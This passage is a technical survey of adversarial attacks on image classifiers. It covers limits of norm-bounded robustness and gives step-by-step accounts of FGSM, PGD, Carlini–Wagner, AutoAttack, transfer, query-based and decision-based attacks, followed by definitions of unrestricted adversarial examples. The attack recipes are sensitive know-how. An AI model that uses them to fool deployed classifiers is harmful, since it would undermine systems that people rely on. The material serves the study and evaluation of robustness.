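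The extreme case is a classifier that answers "3" to everything. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust on every 3, but it gets every other digit wrong. A more realistic classifier first turns every pixel of an MNIST digit fully black or fully white, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this step removes small perturbations and makes the classifier highly robust in $L_\infty$. But it also removes a grey stroke at brightness 0.49, even if that stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

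Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a case where the geometry is exact. A classifier must tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres share a centre in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates and measures length using the rest, which nearly always works on ordinary test points. If a point on the inner sphere has zeros in all the ignored coordinates, adding 0.83 to one of them increases its length to $\sqrt{1 + 0.83^2} \approx 1.3$. The point now belongs to the outer sphere, but the classifier's output hasn't changed. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, keeping its true class the same but shifting length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier gives the wrong answer. A search only for changes in the classifier's output will find the second kind of error and miss the first.

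For their main experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues chose MNIST because many researchers considered norm-bounded robustness nearly solved there. Their attack doesn't use the victim model:

1. Start with a digit, say an 8.
2. Shift, rotate and stretch training digits with other labels, and find the one that comes closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.
3. Change the 8 to make it more like that 3, as measured by the chosen norm.

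When people then labelled the results, the attack had changed their answer in 55% of cases for $L_0$ and 21% for $L_\infty$. On the images where it succeeded, models trained to be robust agreed with the human label less than 58% of the time for $L_0$ and less than 5% for $L_\infty$, while undefended models were less vulnerable.

The $L_\infty$ result nearly follows from the definition. A model that is robust throughout the ball must give the original label at every point in it, including points where people see another digit, so a model proven to be robust is certain to mislabel those points. However, about four in five of the $L_\infty$ attempts failed to change what people saw, and the images were simple digits rather than photographs.

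### Would a smaller budget help?

The natural reply is that these budgets were too big, and that a small enough ball contains only images that share the original's label. The best evidence is in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured the $L_\infty$ distance between images of different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). In MNIST the gap is 0.737, against a typical budget of 0.1. Two other datasets gave similar results after the researchers excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images.

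Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to $r$. This classifier picks the class with the nearest member. If $x$ belongs to class $y$ and an attacker moves it by at most $r$, the new point is within $r$ of class $y$ and at least $2r - r = r$ from every other class, so $y$ is still the nearest (or at worst tied). For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be at most about 27/255.

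But Yang and colleagues measured distances between images already in the dataset. The reply depends on the distance from a photograph of a horse to the nearest possible image that people would call something else, and an attacker can make that image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found such images within 8/255 of CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran a standard set of attacks on their most robust model, which still classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images correctly. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the model.

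Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that at most one of the four raters chose the original label and no person chose it with high confidence. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. The researchers estimate that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming that they correctly labeled every image that the model did. The exact figures are uncertain because all three people were on the research team, but they did much better on the same images before the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also gives an informal report of an 8/255 attack that made both the model and most of a lecture audience see a house as a road, though the audience had only a few labels to choose from.

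A perturbation bound of 8/255 does not guarantee that people will still give the image the same label, at least when the attack targets a model that already resists small perturbations. When people's label does change, robust accuracy scores the model wrongly. It counts a successful attack if the model changes its label as people do, and a successful defence if the model keeps the old one. Such images make up 727 of 10,000, which hardly matters for a model with 30% robust accuracy but matters a good deal for one approaching 90%.

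A smaller budget would remove some of these images, but it would also exclude more harmless changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip and several perturbations of equal $L_\infty$ size, only some of which change the true label. Because the perturbations are the same size, any $L_\infty$ ball around the photograph that excludes the label-changing ones also excludes the harmless ones.

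Robustness within small balls also does not determine how a model classifies the images between them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of ImageNet classifiers, all trained to be robust at 4/255, confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The classifiers in each pair could not both be right, so a more informative test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. Those models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

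## Crafting norm-bounded attacks with gradients and queries

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, which gives about $10^{3780}$ possible images. Attackers can't try them all, so they search the norm ball by following gradients, querying the victim model or developing the attack on a surrogate model.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

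Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the panda picture, in December 2014. It assumes that the loss is a straight-line function of the input near the original image. If $g$ is the input gradient at $x$, then

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The gradient now plays the part of a linear classifier's weights, so the best perturbation within an $L_\infty$ budget again moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

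$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(g)$$

The attack takes a single gradient computation. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact. Take a two-class model of CIFAR-10 images whose 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.01. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, FGSM moves its score towards the wrong label by

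$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, this is enough to flip the prediction for every image whose correct label had a probability below about 72%. Choosing the 3,072 signs at random would typically move the score by only about 0.017.

FGSM also worked on the deep networks of its time. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on a deep network trained on MNIST. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

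It is less clear that deep networks fail because they are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the network was more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that the explanation is false. But Carlini and Wagner had earlier followed the target class's score along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a score can change slope slightly many times and still follow the steady overall trend that an attacker needs.

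A single gradient step can fail badly when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM on this task with ImageNet photographs, using whatever perturbation budget worked best. For an average choice of target label, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time, while a version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues had proposed the small steps in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start and made the resulting attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test of a defence. For an $L_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

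1. Start at a random point in the norm ball around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball: if any value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it to exactly $\varepsilon$ away.
4. Clip every value to between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.
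5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If the model still gives the right label, start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and clipping,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

A pixel value of 250, for example, can range from 242 to 255 under a budget of eight levels. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget.

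A one-dimensional example shows what the small steps achieve. Suppose that an image can move along one line, that $d$ is how far it has moved, and that the budget is 1. The margin is the lead of the right class's score over the best wrong one, so the model is right as long as the margin is positive. Let it be

$$m(d) = (d - 0.4)^2 - 0.05$$

At the start the margin is 0.11 and falling, so the gradient gives the correct direction, which is forwards. FGSM uses the whole budget in one step and moves the image to $d = 1$, where the margin has risen to 0.31. The model still classifies the image correctly because the step has jumped over the region of wrong answers between about 0.18 and 0.62. With steps of 0.1, the margin is 0.04 after one step and $-0.01$ after two, so the image has crossed the boundary by $d = 0.2$.

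The step size still has to suit the problem. With steps of 0.8, the image would move to $d = 0.8$, where the margin is again 0.11 but the slope points back toward 0. The next step would return it to 0, and it would alternate between the two points forever.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much extra steps strengthen an attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, it fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Restarts also helped the attack on their MNIST network, where 40 steps of PGD left 93.2% accuracy with one starting point and 90.4% with twenty.

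Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD on a few images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended far apart in the ball, but at nearly the same loss. Based on this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 network. Later attacks with a different loss and an automatic step size still left a released version with about 44% accuracy. It has held up much less well for networks whose gradients are misleading.

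Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, suggest easy ways to notice such a failure. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, any attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. They ran their own attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed for the search to converge, and thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than taking many steps.

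### The smallest change that works: Carlini and Wagner

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. The alternative is to fix the wrong label and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues had already done this in 2013, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and improved nearly every part of it. Their $L_2$ attack solves

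$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $c$ sets how much the attacker cares about the label relative to the size of the change. For a target label $t$, the function $f$ is

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa \Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the network's raw score before it converts scores to probabilities. While another class scores higher than the target, $f$ is positive and the attack tries to narrow the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ stops falling once the target matches the highest other score, and from then on the attack only tries to shrink the perturbation. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack keeps lowering $f$ until the target leads by $\kappa$.

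To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner don't clip them. They write each value of the attacked image as

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

and search over $w_i$, which can be any number. The hyperbolic tangent lies between $-1$ and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image, and the attacker can use an ordinary optimiser with momentum. (Clipping interferes with momentum, because it changes the image behind the optimiser's back.)

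If $c$ is too small, the attack never changes the label, and if it is too large, the attack crosses the boundary with little weight on keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. This makes the attack typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier $L_2$ methods, though no attack took more than a few minutes.

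They tried seven versions of $f$, and the cross-entropy loss, which most earlier papers recommended, performed worst. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near a confidently classified image and about $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. A value of $c$ large enough for the attack to make progress at the start was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. The best versions of $f$ produced perturbations up to three times smaller.

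On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed a mean $L_2$ distance of 0.33 for an average target label and 0.17 for the easiest, both well below the usual budget of 0.5. DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, needed 0.85. The attack's perturbations were so small that rounding pixel values to whole brightness levels could undo them, so Carlini and Wagner sometimes had to repair the rounded image one pixel at a time.

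The attack has to be adapted for the other norms. The $L_0$ count has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the $L_2$ version, freezes the pixel that contributes least to the result, and repeats until it can't succeed with the pixels that remain. On ImageNet, changing 48 of more than 89,000 pixels was enough on average to cause an untargeted error. The $L_\infty$ norm penalises only the largest change, which makes the optimiser swing back and forth between two pixels. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time the attack gets all the changes below it.

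### AutoAttack

PGD requires the attacker to choose a step size and a loss, and a poor choice makes the model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published in March of that year, tried to remove these choices. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$, as wide as the ball itself, and decides for itself when to halve it. With 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

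- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size didn't change then either.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image so far. In the example above, where the image bounced between 0 and 0.8, no step raised the loss, so APGD would halve the step to 0.4. From either point, that step lands at $d = 0.4$, where the margin is lowest. APGD also adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one.

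The new loss addresses a different problem. Suppose that a network gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 2, and that the first is right. Its probability is about 95%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. If every score were 100 times larger, the network would give the same label to every image, but the probability would round to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD would have nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides this effect out:

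$$\text{DLR} = \frac{Z_{\text{wrong}} - Z_{\text{right}}}{Z_{\text{1st}} - Z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $Z_{\text{right}}$ is the right class's score, $Z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $Z_{\text{1st}}$ and $Z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. In the example the loss is $(7-10)/(10-2) = -0.375$, and it stays the same when the scores are multiplied by 100. The margin in Carlini and Wagner's $f$ also avoids the rounding problem, but its size changes with the scale of the scores.

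AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image with fixed settings: APGD with the cross-entropy loss; APGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn; FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Results for four defended CIFAR-10 models, from papers by Carmon, Pang, Atzmon and Xiao and their colleagues, show why one attack is not enough. The figures are the percentages of test images that each model still classified correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

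| Model | Clean images | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient attacks give roughly the same result on Carmon's model. Pang's model is not robust, but attacking it with the cross-entropy loss makes it look almost perfectly robust. FAB fails completely on Xiao's model, where the gradient-free attack works best.

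The loss seems to matter more than the step size. Over 43 models, the best standard version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD with the same loss lowered this only to 54.00%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. The models differ more than these averages show, though, since most resemble Carmon's and a few resemble Pang's.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. It is now the standard first test, and the RobustBench leaderboard relies on it.

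### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attack crafted on a surrogate model can fool the victim model because models often share mistakes, but its success depends on both models. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack their defended CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients and to 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy with the same defence. Attacks crafted on an undefended copy only reduced accuracy to 86.0%.

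Transfer isn't symmetrical. Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM images on an ordinary MNIST network, and a network they had trained to resist FGSM got 19.6% of them wrong. When they made the images on the FGSM-trained network instead, the ordinary network got 40.9% wrong.

An attack that fits the surrogate too closely exploits quirks that the victim doesn't share. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists FGSM variants meant to prevent this. These variants carry momentum from one step to the next or compute the gradient on randomly transformed copies of the image.

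*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compared recent transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as one of the surrogates. The strongest pixel-space attack fooled ResNet-152, a larger convolutional network, on 98.8% of images, but it fooled ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with a quite different design, on only 39.4%. The paper's own method, which searches in a generative model's latent space, reached 71.3% against ViT-B/16. All of these attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the figures overstate the threat from transfer within the standard ball.

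### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the victim model returns its probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient instead of computing it. The obvious way is to change one pixel value slightly, record how the output changes, and repeat this for every other value. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, this takes over 150,000 queries per gradient.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cut the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. The attacker draws $q$ random directions $u_k$, each a full-size image of noise, and tries a small step $\eta$ both ways along each of them. If $S$ is the quantity to increase, such as the log-probability of a wrong label, the estimate is

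$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2 q \eta} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \big[ S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x - \eta u_k) \big] \, u_k$$

The bracket is approximately $2\eta$ times the slope of $S$ along $u_k$, so each term is the direction multiplied by its slope, which is negative if moving in that direction lowers $S$. The average over all possible noise images is the true gradient. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with $\hat{g}$ in place of $g$.

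With 50 directions, each step takes 100 queries. The estimate is rough because it captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the sampled directions. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the attack's success varied across networks, and suggested that the estimate is unstable for networks whose output changes abruptly.

Later methods use fewer queries. One of them, Bandits, keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it with each query result instead of estimating it from scratch at every step.

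### Random search

Score-based attacks can also do without any estimate of the gradient: change something at random, and keep the change if it helps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this surprisingly efficient. Their $L_\infty$ attack has five steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget $\varepsilon$, at random.
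2. Pick a square at a random position.
3. Within the square, set each channel's change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, again at random, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the right class's lead over the best wrong class, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop as soon as the label is wrong.

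On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels after 8,000 queries. Like APGD's decreasing step size, this schedule makes large changes first and local refinements later.

The shape matters because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square block covers more complete filter windows than any other shape, so it can disturb the first layer more. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. The attack needed an average of 401 queries when it changed randomly scattered pixels, each with its own sign, but only 73 when it changed the same number of pixels in squares with one sign per colour channel.

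Square Attack, at a budget of 0.05, fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 test photographs that the network had classified correctly. Bandits failed on 1.4% of images and needed an average of 727 queries when it succeeded. On VGG-16, an older network, Square Attack needed a median of one query, so the opening stripes alone were usually enough. Both networks were undefended, and the budget was about three times the usual 4/255.

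Random search also works where gradients are misleading. Mądry's MNIST network, trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, appeared to resist $L_2$ attacks as well. At an $L_2$ budget of 2, it was still 59.8% accurate under PGD with 100 restarts, but Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use the weights, reduced its accuracy to 16.7%. A white-box attacker can always run the same search, so whenever a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack was badly chosen.

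### Decision-based attacks

Some systems return only a label. A small change to a correctly classified image then usually produces no visible effect, so an attacker has no slope to measure. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge got round this by starting from the other side, with an image that already has a wrong label, and walking along the decision boundary towards the original. HopSkipJumpAttack (2019) made the walk more efficient by estimating which way the boundary faces. In outline:

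1. Take any image that the model labels differently, such as a photograph of another class.
2. Blend it with the original, halving the interval at each query, to find a blend just on the wrong side of the boundary. Ten queries locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. Add small random perturbations $u_k$ to this blend and record $\phi_k = +1$ for each one that keeps the wrong label and $\phi_k = -1$ for each one that restores the right one.
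4. Average the signed directions, $\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_k \phi_k u_k$, and step along the result, away from the boundary and into the wrong region.
5. Return to step 2 from the new point.

Step 3 works only at the boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label in either direction. The attacked image has the wrong label from the start and gradually comes to look like the original. The attack succeeds once the remaining difference fits within the budget.

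Decision-based attacks use only the model's predicted label, which carries much less information than a probability, so they need more queries. Chen and colleagues compared a decision-based attack with their score-based one on ResNet-50, running both in a latent space rather than on pixels. The decision-based attack did worse even with ten times as many queries.

### The same attack from different libraries

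Most researchers download these attacks from one of several public libraries, and the versions differ. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 model passes per image, counting forward passes and gradient computations separately, enough for about 1,000 steps of PGD.

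To compare attacks without choosing one budget, they plotted robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ for each attack and measured the area $A$ under the curve. A strong attack drives accuracy down quickly and leaves little area. For every image they also recorded the smallest perturbation that any attack had found, which gives the curve of an ideal combined attack. The optimality score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{box}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{box}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

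where $A_{\text{box}}$ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. If the box has area 1, the combined attack leaves 0.3 and some other attack leaves 0.4, the score of that other attack is $0.6/0.7$, or 86%.

Under an $L_1$ budget on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up its passes before it could try small budgets. Extra starts normally strengthen an attack at a single fixed budget, so the low score reflects a mismatch between the setting and the test more than a faulty algorithm. Still, anyone who ran ART with its defaults under the same limit on passes would have overestimated the model's robustness.

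An attack's original code isn't always the safer choice. On ImageNet, under an $L_\infty$ budget, one attack's original code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib used DLR by default. Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed on certain inputs, and note that many implementations return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing attack code before using it to test a model.

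The ranking only partly matches the attacks' reputations. Shaar and colleagues still name FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner as the established benchmarks for white-box attacks. In AttackBench, FGSM was among the five worst $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, with 62.9%, as expected of a single-step attack. Carlini–Wagner did no better there, with 62.5%, and did not make the top five for any norm. The limit on passes put it at a disadvantage, because it usually takes 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, but newer attacks find equally small perturbations in far less time. DDN led for $L_2$ and $\sigma$-zero for $L_0$, while the targeted form of APGD led for $L_\infty$ on both datasets. None of the attacks that came first uses a fixed step size.

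No attack scored 100% for any norm. On some images, a lower-ranked attack found a smaller perturbation than the top-ranked one did.

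## Unrestricted adversarial examples: definitions and borderline cases

AttackBench could score 102 attack implementations without anyone checking the images, because it assumed that every image inside a small norm ball keeps the label of the original. Unrestricted adversarial examples have no such bound, so a definition must specify who decides the correct label, which images are eligible, and whether the attacker must start from an existing image.

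### Any disagreement with people

Two research groups adopted the name "unrestricted adversarial examples" at about the same time in 2018. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define them with an oracle $o$, a function that gives the right label. In practice the oracle stands for human judgement, and it has an answer only for a set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people. If $f$ is the classifier, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

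$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{\, x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \ne f(x) \,\}$$

For comparison, they define the usual perturbation-based kind, where $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of test images:

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{\, x \in \mathcal{O} : \text{some } x' \in \mathcal{T} \text{ has } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x) \,\}$$

Every image in $\mathcal{A}_p$ satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, so it also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. The panda with faint noise is therefore an unrestricted adversarial example too. "Unrestricted" means that the attacker may exceed a norm limit but doesn't have to.

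Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on the existing sign or replace it with a new one made to mislead the classifier. The new sign may have a different font or size, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign.

The formula doesn't require an attacker or any intent, so it also covers ordinary errors. OpenAI's broad definition from 2017 requires that someone designed the input to cause a mistake. Song and colleagues clearly have attackers in mind, and $\mathcal{A}_u$ is easiest to read as the set of images an attacker can choose from.

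*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) keeps the formula but enlarges $\mathcal{O}$ to include any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. A crude cartoon of a stop sign would then count as adversarial if the model misclassified it.

### Confident errors on unambiguous pictures

The other 2018 definition comes from Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest, in which an attacker wins with an image if all the human judges agree on its label and the model confidently gives the wrong one. Both requirements are stricter than those of Song and colleagues, who took a majority vote among five crowd workers and counted any wrong answer from the model.

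Suppose four out of five people read a scrawled digit as a 4, one reads it as a 9, and the model labels it a 9. The label is wrong by majority vote, but the contest's standard would reject the picture as ambiguous. Or suppose a model classifies an obvious bicycle as a bird with 51% confidence. Song and colleagues would count this as an error, whereas Brown and colleagues allow a low-confidence prediction to be treated as an abstention. They are interested in systems that can detect their own uncertainty, such as a home assistant that asks its owner to confirm a doubtful command before sending a private message.

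Neither definition requires the attacker to start from an original picture. Brown and colleagues explicitly include "guess-and-check", where an attacker tries likely inputs until the model gets one wrong.

### Three conditions relative to an original

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing unrestricted attacks on people, found earlier discussions imprecise and proposed a stricter definition. They start with an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that no $L_p$ limit on pixel changes characterises, and obtains $x'$. This is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

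1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to $x'$ is the one they most often give to $x$.
2. Attack success: the model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people most often give it.
3. $\Delta$-imperceptibility: people rate $x'$ as hardly more modified than original images. If $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified an image seems, then

$$\big|\, \mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)] \,\big| \le \Delta$$

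Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.2 in their own analysis. The assumptions about $x$ rule out two kinds of false success. If the model already got $x$ wrong, an attacker could claim success without changing anything. If $x$ had two valid labels, an attacker could push the model from one to the other and call the result an error.

"Imperceptibility" here means that people find $x'$ about as natural as other pictures from the same source, even if they can tell it apart from the original. A photograph of a red car recoloured blue could pass easily, although anybody who saw both versions would notice the difference. The comparison with the source also matters for old or stylised pictures. ImageNet photographs often have low resolution and odd lighting, so an attacked image with the same flaws can pass.

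Fazlija and colleagues present their definition as a precise form of what earlier work, including the contest, described informally. This overstates the similarity, because the contest requires neither an original image nor a natural appearance. For simplicity, they also exclude images generated from scratch, which leaves out the attack by Song and colleagues that helped give the subject its name.

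Most published attacks start from an original. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, list fifteen earlier unrestricted methods. Eleven alter a single image, three produce a new image of a class such as "dog", and one can do either. Their own attack can also work from an identity, such as one particular corgi, which it shows in new poses and places. The original is then a set of photographs, and the single-image attack is the special case where the set has one member. Working from a set instead of a single image gives the attacker much more freedom, and it raised the success rate for a chosen wrong label from 59% to 98% on the network under attack.

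### Must the attack escape notice?

*SCOOTER*'s third condition is the most disputed part of these definitions. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives the usual reason for requiring small perturbations to be imperceptible, which is to ensure that they don't alter the content of the image. Zhang and colleagues extend the requirement to unrestricted attacks, and say the essence of the subject is fooling machines without people noticing.

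In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argue that attackers may not care whether a change is visible, because many models run without anyone checking each input. Even people who notice a strange sticker may not understand its purpose and may take it for art.

The medical paper's reason for requiring imperceptibility is good when nobody is available to label the attacked image. It is much weaker when people do label the image, because they can confirm directly that the content has survived. The remaining reason is stealth, which matters only if somebody is watching. The action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues already distinguish an attacker who has to get past guards, and so needs a non-suspicious input, from one who only has to deliver some content. It therefore seems better to put imperceptibility in the threat model than in the definition.

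The choice has large consequences. The panda with orange fur meets the first two *SCOOTER* conditions but would almost certainly fail the third. In *SCOOTER*'s human study, all six published attacks failed the third condition.

### Bounded or unbounded, input-specific or universal

Whether a norm limits the change is independent of whether the attacker computes the change for one particular input or seeks a single change that works on many. Papers often conflate these two choices by describing attacks as "small perturbations computed for one image" or "large stickers that work anywhere".

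| | Input-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | Faint noise computed for one photograph of a panda | One faint noise pattern that an attacker can add to almost any photograph |
| **Unbounded** | New colours chosen for one photograph of a panda | A printed sticker that makes a classifier answer "toaster" in many scenes |

The table covers changes to existing inputs. An image generated from scratch has no norm limit, but the distinction between input-specific and universal attacks doesn't apply because there is no input to change.

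Bounded universal perturbations are to be expected for a linear classifier with two classes. The input gradient is the weight vector $w$ for every image, so the same perturbation, $-\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, lowers every image's score the most. If the classes are 3s and 7s, for example, one pattern pushes every 3 towards 7, and its negative does the reverse. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so there is much less reason to expect one perturbation to work on many images.

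Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such perturbations exist anyway. They looked for a single perturbation $v$ with

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\big( f(x+v) \ne f(x) \big) \ge r$$

where $x$ is a random natural image and $r$ is the share of images on which the attacker wants the label to change. Their algorithm builds $v$ gradually:

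1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image $x_i$. If $v$ already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise find the smallest extra change that takes $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary, and add it to $v$.
4. Project $v$ back into the norm ball.
5. Go through the whole set repeatedly until $v$ changes enough labels.

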